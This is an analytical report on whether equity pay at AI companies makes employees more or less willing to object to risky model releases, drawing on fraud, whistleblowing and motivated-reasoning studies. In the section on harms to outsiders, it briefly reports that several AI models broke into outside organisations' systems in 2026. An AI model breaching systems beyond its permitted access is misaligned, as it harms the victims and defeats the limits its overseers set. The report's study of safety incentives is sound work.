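If a founder has $20 billion in equity and their opinion shifts the chance of a delay by 50 percentage points, their expected loss from a lower share price is 2% × 50% × $20 billion, or $200 million. Founders have little to forfeit, because they already own nearly all their shares. A senior safety manager might fall between these two cases, with $100 million in equity, $30 million of it unvested, and an opinion that shifts the chance of a delay by 10 points.

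| | Stake | Influence on the chance of delay | Expected loss through the price | Expected loss through forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $15 million | 1 point | $3,000 | $250,000 |
| Senior safety manager | $100 million | 10 points | $200,000 | $1.5 million |
| Founder | $20 billion | 50 points | $200 million | Close to zero |

An ordinary employee has little financial reason to fear a delay but good reason to fear for their job. Anyone who would give up $3,000 to make a needed delay one percentage point more likely should be willing to speak up, as long as they feel safe from retaliation. A founder's main concern is the financial cost of the delay.

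Dollar amounts exaggerate how much the price loss matters to the founder, since a person with $20 billion will hardly notice losing $200 million. Economists often assume that people value equal percentage changes in wealth equally, so that going from $1 million to $2 million matters as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. On that assumption, and counting only their shares as wealth, the risk of forfeiture matters about twice as much to the employee as the price loss does to the founder. But founders may also value their percentage of the company for reasons other than spending, such as control or status, which this calculation leaves out.

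The essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that nearly everyone at AI companies whose job is to sound the alarm risks losing huge sums by doing so. This is plausible for losses from forfeiture, but whether it holds for losses from a fall in the share price depends on how much influence the person has and on what the alarm would lead to. The essay's scenario is a company that stops building and releasing new models, which would cost shareholders far more than 2%. If the share price fell by half, the employee's expected loss would rise from $3,000 to $75,000, still less than a third of the forfeiture figure.

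The 5% is a guess, and the true number probably differs a lot between a polite memo and a call to a journalist. The $250,000 may also be too high for someone whom a rival would hire. If the new employer replaced four-fifths of the lost equity, the expected loss would be $50,000. *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* models a labour market in which workers get better outside offers when their own company does well, and this seems to describe AI research fairly well. But a person with a reputation for going public might get fewer offers.

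At a private company the figure could be too low, because the employer also controls who may sell shares. Suppose a former employee has $10 million of vested shares, and being shut out of tender offers would halve what those shares are worth to them. A 5% chance of being shut out would then add $250,000 to the expected cost.

If the price channel dominates, people with larger stakes should be quieter whether or not their equity has vested. If the forfeiture channel dominates, people who hold unvested equity and fear dismissal should be quieter, and people should become more outspoken soon after a large award vests.

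### Would a delay lower the price?

The example assumes that investors dislike delays. But on 30 November 2026, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons, and its shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An employee whose shares were worth $15 million at the previous close would have gained about $2.4 million, about eight times what they would have lost in a 2% fall.

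The rise shouldn't be credited to the delay, because other news could explain it. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions speculation about strong November revenue, reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and the stock's addition to the MSCI indexes, which many funds track. AI shares in general were also recovering that day, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* classed the delay as bad news for the stock because it could hold up progress in a fast-moving market. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the company's launch delays "costly", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

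The delay may have held back a rise that would otherwise have been 18%, or investors may have liked it. One day can't show which, but it does make it hard to believe that a six-week delay always causes a large, visible loss. If employees have drawn the same lesson, the price channel is weaker than the 2% would imply. They have to decide before the price moves, so their expectations matter more here than the actual change.

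### Harms that fall on outsiders

A share price reflects the costs that investors expect the company to bear, such as lost customers, fines and damages. It leaves out harm to other people that the company never pays for. Several AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three organisations breached by Anthropic's models, three companies breached by Google's Gemini, and the AI start-up Hugging Face, breached by OpenAI's models. The victims had to deal with the intrusions, while the developers' shareholders bore only the cost of any resulting claims, lost business or repairs.

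Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company is worth $1 trillion and that releasing a model now, instead of waiting, adds 2% to its value, or $20 billion, but brings a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than the company's $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion and the release leaves them at least $10 billion better off. An employee with 0.001% of the company gains $100,000 from a decision that costs the world $30 billion on balance.

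Shareholders may also be slower to release a safe model than is best for the public. Customers and patients may get far more from a useful model than they pay for it, and the share price leaves out this benefit as well.

A large enough catastrophe could harm employees and their families, and their shares would not make up for that. Even a purely selfish employee who took this risk seriously would therefore have a reason to object to a dangerous release. But that reason is no stronger than their neighbours', while the gain from the release goes to people who hold shares.

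If employees' interests differ from the public's because some harms fall on people outside the company, we would expect employees with large stakes to object readily to flaws that would embarrass the company and less readily to flaws that would mostly hurt outsiders. This prediction would be wrong if internal safety reports showed that these employees were equally concerned about both.

### The appetite for risk

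Options with an exercise price close to the share price gain more from a rise than they lose from a fall, so someone with a lot of them might favour a risky release over a delay with the same expected value. Few of Anthropic's options are of this kind, so this effect is probably weak there at present. It would matter more at a company that kept granting options after its price had risen. If the effect is real, employees with options near the current price should take more risks than colleagues who hold the same value in shares.

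Large shareholdings may well have the opposite effect. An employee with nearly all their wealth in one company has good reason to dislike big swings in its share price, even if the average outcome is attractive. An outside investor who owns hundreds of stocks can much more easily tolerate a 10% chance of disaster at one of them. By this reasoning, an employee with $15 million in shares and little else should be more cautious than the company's outside shareholders. Selling some of the shares and buying other assets can reduce that caution.

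### When all colleagues hold the same asset

In the calculations so far, everyone sees the danger and decides whether it is worth mentioning. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who would prefer not to see it. They work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each can accept bad news, or ignore it and keep enjoying the hope of a good outcome. Those who ignore it keep working on a project they should drop.

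Denial spreads among colleagues when one person's denial makes things worse for the others. Suppose a project is going badly and everyone who presses on adds to the final loss. The more colleagues press on, the worse the truth becomes for anyone who faces it, and the more tempting it is to ignore it. If colleagues' misplaced optimism instead does some good, as it might in a sports team, the truth becomes easier to bear and denial tends to limit itself.

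Bénabou derives a condition under which a group could settle either into shared realism or into shared denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the chance, before any news arrives, that the project is good. θH is the project's value if the news is good, and θL is its value if the news is bad, which is negative for a harmful project. The part of each person's payoff that depends on colleagues is 1 − α. Suppose θH = 1 and θL = −1. If people began 90% confident, the left side is 0.2, and the group can fall into denial once more than a fifth of each person's payoff depends on the others, provided people have a suitable taste for hopeful thoughts. If they began only 50% confident, the left side is 1, and no degree of dependence is enough. High initial confidence makes group denial possible, and shares increase the risk by tying everyone's wealth to everyone else's decisions.

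The condition doesn't depend directly on the number of employees. Being unable to affect the outcome leads a free-rider to ignore their stake, but in Bénabou's model it can make bad news unbearable. This kind of group pressure could therefore influence the thousands of employees on whom the price channel has little effect.

Bénabou expects collective denial to be most likely in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily get out. In a hierarchy, denial spreads mainly from leaders to staff, because leaders' mistakes hurt staff more than staff's mistakes hurt leaders. He points to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its stock, and most never moved their money out, though they could have at almost any time. At the investment bank Bear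 Stearns, employees held 30% of the stock until the last day. These examples fit the theory, but loyalty, inertia or ordinary misjudgment could also explain them.

The model gives a group a reason to protect dissenters before there is any bad news. Once the news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence the person who brings it, even if they would have voted for protection a year earlier. And a fall in how much each person has riding on their colleagues should make denial less likely. Staff at a newly listed company should thus become more willing to discuss bad news as they sell shares and spread their money. If they become no more realistic, that would count against Bénabou's account. (Whether a financial interest also biases one person's judgment without any help from the group is a matter for experiments.)

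### Reasons for caution

A stake can also make its owner more careful, because a serious accident could lower the share price far more than a delay would. If an accident would halve the price and a delay would lower it by 2%, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of an accident by more than four percentage points. An obvious flaw should worry every shareholder, and employees are likely to hear about it first. Staff with valuable stakes sometimes speak up. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns. If this effect is strong, employees with large stakes should be the most eager to delay a model whose failure would be public and expensive.

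Long vesting should add to this caution. An employee who can't sell for two years has little reason to care about next month's price. By the time they can sell, a six-week delay will hardly matter, while an accident might still be in the courts. But long vesting also leaves the employee with more to forfeit, so the same four-year schedule can make them care about the company's future and afraid to argue with their manager about it. The caution also weakens as a sale approaches. Staff and founders who will soon sell have a reason to want good news before the sale and bad news after it, so objections to a release should be rarer in the weeks before a large sale than in the weeks after.

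Employees who dissent together can each risk less money and have more influence than one who dissents alone. If 100 employees, each with the same stake as before, sign a letter, they might make a delay 40 percentage points more likely. The company can hardly dismiss them all, so each signer's chance of losing their job might be 0.5%. Each would then expect to lose $145,000, with $120,000 from a lower share price and $25,000 from forfeiture. The employee acting alone had an expected loss of $253,000 and made a delay only one percentage point more likely. A threat to resign together is stronger still, because a company may not be able to replace its researchers quickly. Employees can also vote any shares that carry voting rights, although unexercised options and unvested RSUs normally have no vote.

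The theory predicts that equity makes collective action more likely and more effective, but not whether staff would use this power for safety. People whose wealth depends on the same share price can also unite against a decision that threatens it.

Employees who have already sold enough shares to live on for good can also more easily risk raising objections. The employee with $10 million in vested shares they are free to sell and a new hire with $200,000 in savings each have $5 million unvested and face an expected forfeiture of $250,000. If people value equal percentage changes in wealth equally, the risk weighs about eight times as heavily on the new hire, who would lose 96% of their wealth, counting the unvested shares.

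If financial independence makes employees more willing to object, open dissent should increase after tender offers and after lock-ups end. But rich employees can also afford to leave without saying anything. If those most worried about safety leave first, the company loses them as internal critics. A wave of departures after a listing could reflect either moral objections or long-held plans to retire early.

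### What decides the direction

For someone who thinks only about money, most of these effects fit into one sum. The expected gain from speaking up is

influence × (accident losses avoided − cost of the delay) × stake − chance of losing the job × unvested equity

where accident losses and the cost of the delay are percentages of the share price. Suppose that a delay would spare the company a 20% chance of losing half its value. That avoids an expected loss of 10% at a cost of 2%, a net benefit of 8%. The founder with $20 billion and a 50-point influence gains $800 million by asking for the delay. The employee with $15 million and a one-point influence gains $12,000, and still has well over $200,000 to lose through forfeiture. Even when caution is clearly good for the company, its share price doesn't make it worthwhile for an ordinary employee to take a 5% risk with their job.

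Whether equity pushes most staff towards or away from caution depends mainly on how likely retaliation is, how much of their equity is unvested, whether the employer can stop them selling the rest, and how many colleagues would join them in objecting. Their views on how a delay would affect the stock matter much less. A founder, or anyone else with real influence over a release, must weigh the cost of a delay against the cost of an accident. They will lean towards caution if the company would have to pay for most of the harm and the harm would come to light before they can sell. If victims can't recover their losses, or the damage takes years to appear, they will lean towards release.

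Bénabou's group pressure affects what people believe the numbers in the sum are, so it can't be included as one of them. An employee who has persuaded themselves that the chance of an accident is 1% instead of 20% will sincerely conclude that the delay isn't worth it. Protecting that employee from dismissal wouldn't help, because they have no concern to raise.

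## Studies of equity pay, risk and whistleblowing in other industries

Researchers have tested some of these predictions at ordinary public companies, mostly by studying accounting fraud. Fraud is easier to study than most misconduct because it leaves records, such as shareholder lawsuits and settlements, and it sometimes becomes clear who knew and who spoke up.

### Stock options at companies accused of misreporting

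The study closest to this report's question is *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). It examines whether companies that misreport their finances grant more stock options to rank-and-file employees (everyone below senior management), and whether larger grants are associated with less whistleblowing.

The study drew its sample from shareholder lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, that accused a company of financial misreporting. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies, with a combined 1,243 years of alleged misreporting (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). The study compared these companies with every other company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay. Some of the accusations were probably wrong, and some companies in the comparison group had probably misreported without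 being sued. Both errors would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

Posner (2016), a lawyer's summary of the study, gives the average grants to rank-and-file staff:

| | Options granted, as a percentage of shares outstanding |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
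| Comparison group | 1.62% |

Grants rose while the alleged misreporting lasted and fell by a third once it was public. But most of the gap between the accused companies and the others was there from the start. The accused companies were already granting 0.55 percentage points more than the comparison group, and the misreporting period added only 0.32. (Fortune's account, Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, says accused companies granted 14% more than companies not accused. On these averages that gap is 54%, and 14% is roughly the increase over the accused companies' own earlier grants.)

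Call and colleagues then compared accused companies that had an employee whistleblower with those that had none. Companies with a whistleblower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 2.44% at companies without one. Employees' total option holdings were also lower at companies with a whistleblower, at 3.47% compared with 6.14%. Only about 10% of the accused companies had a whistleblower, according to Morris, so the lower figures are based on roughly 65 companies.

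Rajgopal, one of the three researchers, said that even a small increase in stock incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. But the sums per person seem too small for this to be the whole explanation. At a hypothetical company worth $5 billion, where 10,000 rank-and-file employees hold options on 6.14% of the shares, the options would cover an average of $30,700 of stock per person. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around a fraud's exposure. A fall of that size would reduce the average employee's gains by at most $6,140, or by at most $3,470 if the options covered 3.47% of the shares.

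Few people would base a decision to report a fraud, and risk their career, on a difference of $2,670. The averages may hide larger sums, because the people in a position to know about a fraud are often more senior and may hold many more options than their colleagues. Even so, other explanations for the pattern are worth considering.

### Other reasons to grant options

Call and colleagues describe their evidence as circumstantial because they couldn't observe why employees did or didn't report. In a published discussion of the study, Sloan (2016) agrees and finds the results "puzzling in several respects".

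Sloan offered two other explanations, which *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) later tested. The first is that a company short of cash has a reason both to make its accounts look better than they are and to pay staff in options instead of money. The second is that a company that has inflated its share price by misreporting can pay staff cheaply in options, because staff value the options at the inflated price. When the misreporting comes out, the share price collapses and options are no longer a cheap way to pay. Overpriced shares could therefore explain both the rise and the fall in grants, even if managers never considered whistleblowers.

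Accounting rules gave managers another reason to grant options. When Oyer and Schaefer did their research, US companies could leave ordinary option grants out of their reported expenses, so a manager might have favored options solely to make profits look higher.

Company size may explain the smaller grants at companies with whistleblowers. In Oyer and Schaefer's random sample of public companies, those with broad option plans averaged 970 employees, compared with about 10,000 at those without. A larger company has more people who might notice and report fraud, and it tends to grant options on a smaller percentage of its shares. Companies with whistleblowers would therefore tend to have smaller grants even if options had no effect on whistleblowing.

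Industry could matter in a similar way. US law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, which gives staff in healthcare and defence more reason to come forward. Computer and internet companies, where this reward is less often available, made up 26% of the companies with broad plans in Oyer and Schaefer's sample and 7% of those without. Company culture could matter too. According to Athens CEO, Call and colleagues found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock. Researchers can adjust for size and industry, but culture is much harder to measure well.

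Holderness and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying companies whether or not anyone had accused them of fraud. They used 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016 and largely compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies, such as industry, couldn't explain the result. They looked for earnings management, meaning choices that give investors a misleading picture of results without necessarily breaking the law. For instance, a factory can make more goods than it can sell, which spreads the fixed costs over more units and makes each unit sold look cheaper to produce.

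Companies did more of this when their staff held more options. Neither cash shortages nor overpriced shares explained the result, though cash shortages seemed to affect how many options companies granted in a given year. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, as expected if free-riding weakens the incentive in large ones, and weaker where more of the board was independent.

This is better evidence that staff options are associated with worse conduct, but it doesn't establish who was responsible. Executives may have ordered the extra production, and Holderness and colleagues say they couldn't separate the executives' role from that of staff. They also studied actions, such as selling on overly generous credit, whereas the main worry about staff at AI companies is that they will fail to object.

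### The accountants who could object

Corporate accountants are a closer comparison for that because, like safety evaluators, they check work that the company's leaders would like to present favourably, and they can refuse to go along with it.

Armstrong, Kepler, Larcker and Shi obtained pay records for individual accounting staff at 384 US public companies from 2000 to 2004. They summarise an early version of the work in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *How Accounting Employees’ Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (2022). Companies that paid their accountants well tended to produce better financial reports. They also found some evidence that reports were worse where equity and earnings-linked bonuses together made up more of the accountants' pay. Both patterns were stronger at companies whose senior executives had more to gain from misreporting.

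The finding on contingent pay is the relevant one here, but it is less secure than the finding on the level of pay. The abstract of the published version, *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024), reports the result for the level of pay but doesn't mention contingent pay. The earlier version's result on contingent pay also combines equity with cash bonuses, so equity may have contributed little to it.

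The evidence on the level of pay is stronger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forced US companies to meet higher reporting standards. Companies with poor accounts before the law raised their accountants' salaries, and those that gave the biggest raises improved their accounts the most. But they also hired more accountants, and the law required improvement anyway, so the raises can't explain all of the improvement.

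*Why Do Companies Cook the Books?* (Murray 2023), from Stanford's business school, reports Armstrong's explanation that a well-paid accountant has more to lose by ignoring problems in the accounts. Here the forfeiture channel encourages honesty. People with valuable jobs try to avoid whatever is likely to lose them the job. That leads them to check the accounts thoroughly if the board's audit committee punishes bad ones, but to keep quiet if a manager punishes objections. Consistent with this, the 2024 paper found a stronger association between high pay and good reporting where the audit committee was more independent of management.

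### Product recalls and corporate risk

Work on product safety is scarcer. The best-known study, *Throwing caution to the wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015), looks at chief executives. According to the Consumer Law & Policy Blog, the sample came from two industries closely regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration and left out companies with less than $10 million in sales or assets. Wowak and colleagues calculated the percentage of each chief executive's pay that came as options, averaged over two years. They then checked whether the company had any product recalls, and how many.

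Companies that gave their chief executive a larger share of pay in options had more recalls. Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, so a 10% yearly chance of a recall, for example, would rise to 13.5%.

Options are usually thought to encourage risk-taking. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that boards use them to offset chief executives' natural caution, since executives can lose their income, job and reputation if a venture fails. Some extra recalls may therefore be a side effect of risks that the board wanted. A board planning several ambitious new products might also choose to pay in options, in which case the recalls would come from the products rather than the pay.

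Recalls are also an awkward measure of safety. A recall shows both that a product had a fault and that the company acted on it, so a company that hid its faults would have fewer recalls and look safer.

The result probably has little bearing on most staff at Anthropic, whose options behave almost exactly like shares. It may not apply well to the founders either, since they hold mostly shares. The effect was also weaker for chief executives who had founded their companies and for those who had been in the job longer, according to a summary from NC State University.

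Bova, Kolev and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk*, found that companies tend to have lower risk when non-executive employees hold more stock. Earlier research had found that companies also take less risk when executives hold more stock, but more risk when executives hold more options. The 2015 finding is therefore consistent with the recall study, which was about options. Bova and colleagues conclude that employees who hold stock have a reason to reduce risk and some ability to do so. But the causation could partly run the other way, because people are happier to hold shares in a company that already seems safe.

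Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) found that share ownership, both by executives and by other staff, was associated with lower risk at European banks between 2005 and 2019, though this depended on whether employees had the ability and incentive to take risks. Banks are a useful case because taxpayers and depositors sometimes bear part of the cost of a failure. But shareholders also lose heavily when a bank fails, so cautious shareholders and the public mostly want the same thing. The study therefore doesn't show that staff would protect other people when their own shares weren't at risk.

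Share ownership may also reduce fraud. Companies introduced employee share plans in different years, so Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023) could compare the change in fraud at companies that had started a plan with the change over the same period at companies that hadn't. They concluded in *Do non-executive employees matter in curbing corporate financial fraud?* that the plans reduce fraud.

This looks like the opposite of what Call and colleagues found, and part of the difference may be real, since share plans and options give people different incentives. But researchers can normally count only the frauds that somebody discovers. If share plans made employees keep quiet, fewer frauds would be discovered, and the plans would appear to have reduced fraud. Some companies may also start a plan as part of a wider effort to improve how they are run, which could itself reduce fraud.

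### Who exposes fraud, and what it pays

Dyck and colleagues studied who brings frauds to light. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and removed cases that looked weak. This left 216 cases, and their searches returned about 800 news articles on each. They looked for the person or organisation that started the process of exposing each fraud, who wasn't always the one the press had made famous. For Enron, they credited a regional edition of The Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

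In 152 cases the fraud came out by some route other than the company's own governance. Employees revealed 17% of these, more than any other group, probably because they came across the evidence in the course of their work. Auditors revealed about 10% and the SEC 7%. Shareholders, who had the clearest financial interest in the company's health, revealed only 3%.

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after adjustments for differences between industries. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average, slightly more than the $44 million of equity the average Anthropic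 employee held at the listing.

In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower didn't come forward by name. Among those who did, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. This is much higher than the 5% chance of losing the job in the earlier calculations, but it covers people who took serious fraud allegations outside the company, not people who wrote a critical memo. The 82% figure may still understate the danger, because employees who expected the worst treatment presumably stayed silent and so aren't in the data. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's legal protection for employees had no detectable effect on how often they exposed fraud.

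Dyck and colleagues also ran a small test of employee equity. In their statistical model, people with a financial stake in the company, such as shareholders, were no more likely than others to expose fraud. The result didn't change when they added to this group employees at companies where option holdings averaged more than $6,699 per employee, the top quarter of the sample. This is a weak test of whether options discourage staff from reporting fraud, because it put employees in the same group as shareholders, auditors and analysts. The $6,699 threshold is also small compared with equity at Anthropic, where the average employee's holding is worth over 6,500 times as much.

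### How much carries over to AI companies

A single employee can bring down the share price by reporting a fraud, but usually not by raising a safety concern, because other people decide what to do about it. In the hypothetical $5 billion company, exposing the fraud costs the average employee up to $6,140 through the fall in the share price. The AI employee in the earlier example had nearly 500 times as much stock but expected to lose only $3,000 through a fall in its price. If options discourage people from speaking up mainly through the share price, the effect could be weaker at an AI company, even though its employees hold far more stock.

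The answer is the opposite if employees fear forfeiting their equity. That AI employee had $5 million unvested, while the average employee at the invented company held options on $30,700 of stock. Those options were worth less than $30,700, and some may already have vested. The totals that Call and colleagues compared don't show whether employees feared a lower stock price or the loss of their options, so we can't tell from them which answer is right.

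The law also gives fraud whistleblowers an incentive that safety evaluators often lack. Dyck and colleagues thought that for many of the employees in their sample, the main benefit of reporting was avoiding legal liability for taking part in the fraud. An evaluator usually faces no such liability for staying silent about a lawful release, and usually can't claim a reward for reporting concerns about it.

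The evidence is also less clear-cut in AI evaluation than in accounting. An accountant who finds a false invoice knows that something is wrong and only has to decide whether to report it. An AI evaluator may have a test result that could mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test is badly designed. Equity might then affect how the evaluator interprets the result, before there is anything to report. Studies of fraud can't detect this effect because they start with misconduct that somebody identified. If a company releases a risky model and nothing goes wrong, there may be no lawsuit, recall or other record showing that staff should have objected.

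Most objections to a model will be raised inside the company, but the whistleblowing studies count reports to regulators or the media, and most of the analysis by Dyck and colleagues excludes frauds that companies caught themselves. Employees who won't go to a journalist may still argue freely in a meeting. An AI company could have very few whistleblowers either because its employees are afraid or because its managers listen to them.

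Employees' stakes in frontier AI companies are so large that any numerical forecast from these studies would be unreliable. Anthropic's 1.77 billion options equal 13.4% of its shares outstanding, more than twice the 6.14% at the accused companies that had no whistleblower. The median grant to a middle manager in Oyer and Schaefer's survey was worth $92,000, about a year's salary. Hardly anyone could retire on that, but many early Anthropic employees could retire on the equity they have already vested. The effect of equity might keep growing with the amount, or it might reverse once people no longer need the job. These samples include too few very rich employees to tell which.

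The findings about oversight depend less on the size of the stakes. Staff options were associated with less earnings management at companies with more independent boards, and high pay for accountants was associated with better reports at companies with more independent audit committees. If the same holds at AI companies, the effect of an evaluator's equity will depend partly on whether the people who set the evaluator's pay and can dismiss the evaluator also want to release the model.

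## Experiments on judgment when the judge has money at stake

Unlike fraud studies, laboratory experiments can show whether a financial interest changes what people believe. The experimenter decides at random who gains from which answer, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from what they stood to gain.

An employee with shares might conclude from a test result that a model is dangerous and say nothing. The shares might also sway the employee's judgment, so that they sincerely conclude from the same result that the model is fine. Psychologists call the second case motivated reasoning. People who want a certain answer look harder for evidence in its favour and check unwelcome evidence more strictly, while still feeling impartial. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" and argues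 that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

An anonymous reporting channel can help employees who are keeping quiet about their concerns, but not those who sincerely believe the model is safe. Good intentions may not help that second group. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, point out that few doctors plan to harm patients for money. But when the best treatment is unclear, a doctor who honestly asks what is best for the patient can still settle on the treatment that pays the doctor most.

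Experimenters can separate dishonesty from sincere error by asking for two answers, one in public, where a slanted answer pays, and one in private, where only accuracy pays. People who slant the public answer but get the private one right know that their public answer is wrong.

### Taking a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had students play the two sides of a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same case file and guessed what the judge would award, with a bonus for a close guess. They then bargained over a settlement that determined their pay, and lost money to legal costs if they held out. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the file, the gap shrank by more than half, and the share of pairs that failed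 to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

The timing matters because people who already know their side read the file differently. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to this selective evaluation of information, and they found a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards negotiating in Pennsylvania. They also report that asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias.

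In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same file about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients and then gave the experimenters a private valuation, which earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

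Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a reward from the client afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. Agents on flat pay still favored their client in their valuations, even though they gained nothing from the client's success. With only 56 agents across the three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of money. In a second round with 112 new people, all agents received flat pay, and the gap in valuations was smaller but still clear, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million.

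The agents may have repeated in private what they had already told their clients, to avoid feeling inconsistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but think working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

They also gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Auditors who read that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who read that they were working for an outside investor. Nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's former auditor, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Those told that the company had hired them also valued the disputed items more in its favor, but that difference wasn't statistically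 significant.

If much of the bias comes from belonging to a side, an AI evaluator who owns no shares but sits with the product team may still lean towards release. Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity would then remove only part of the bias.

### Gaining from one answer

Money can also bias people who have no client or side to argue for. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. Half were "farmers", who earned an extra £1 for every £1,000 by which the price exceeded £4,000. The others were "bakers", who earned £1 more for every £1,000 the price was lower. Some sessions paid half these amounts. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

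On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, a gap of nearly 4% of the possible range. This excludes 13 students who admitted to deliberately skewing their answers. With them included, the gap is £390. The gap could understate the bias, because a cautious farmer might predict a low price as insurance, to collect the accuracy bonus if the harvest sold badly.

Mayraz used the experiment to compare two theories. In one, people trade the pleasure of hopeful beliefs against the cost of being wrong:

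bias = w × κσ² / α

Here κ is how much the person gains from a favourable outcome, σ² is how uncertain they are, α is the reward for accuracy, and w reflects how much they enjoy looking forward to good news. In the other theory, hope affects belief whatever the cost:

bias = ψ × κσ²

where ψ is how optimistic the person is. According to the trade-off theory, raising the accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 should cut the bias to a fifth. The measured gap between farmers and bakers instead rose from £298 to £645. The rise could be chance, but a fall to a fifth is hard to reconcile with the data. This suggests that paying evaluators for accurate forecasts might not remove their bias, although £5 was still less than the £12 that could depend on the price.

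Both theories predict more bias when people are more uncertain, and Mayraz found this. The gap was £635 for the charts that students found hardest to read and £269 for the others. Students who were more confident in their predictions also seemed more biased, which is evidence against the idea that they thought the task was hopeless and picked whatever number they liked. Halving the stakes roughly halved the gap, but too few students took part in those sessions to rule out chance. Mayraz called for replications, and later experiments on wishful thinking have had somewhat mixed results.

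### Admitting the conflict

A company might disclose an evaluator's shares to address the conflict of interest they create. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which disclosure made advice worse. He published the experiment with George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005. Some of the 147 student participants estimated the value of jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, after a brief look from a distance. They earned up to $5 for accuracy. Other students examined the jars closely and advised the estimators. Some advisors earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned up to $5.50 when it was too high. Advisors also gave private estimates, for which they earned up to $2 for accuracy.

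| Advisor's incentive | Advisor's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's final guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guess, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The private estimates didn't differ significantly, so these advisors mostly knew that they were exaggerating. Disclosure doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisors felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, and that they also inflated their advice to offset the discount they expected. Estimators discounted the advice, but not enough. Because people tended to undervalue the jars, the inflated advice brought the average guess close to the true value. But individual guesses were more scattered, and the average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

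Cain and his co-authors found the same pattern in advice when 261 people estimated house prices. For houses that had sold for about $190,000, advisors who gained from high estimates suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) went on to test the psychological explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

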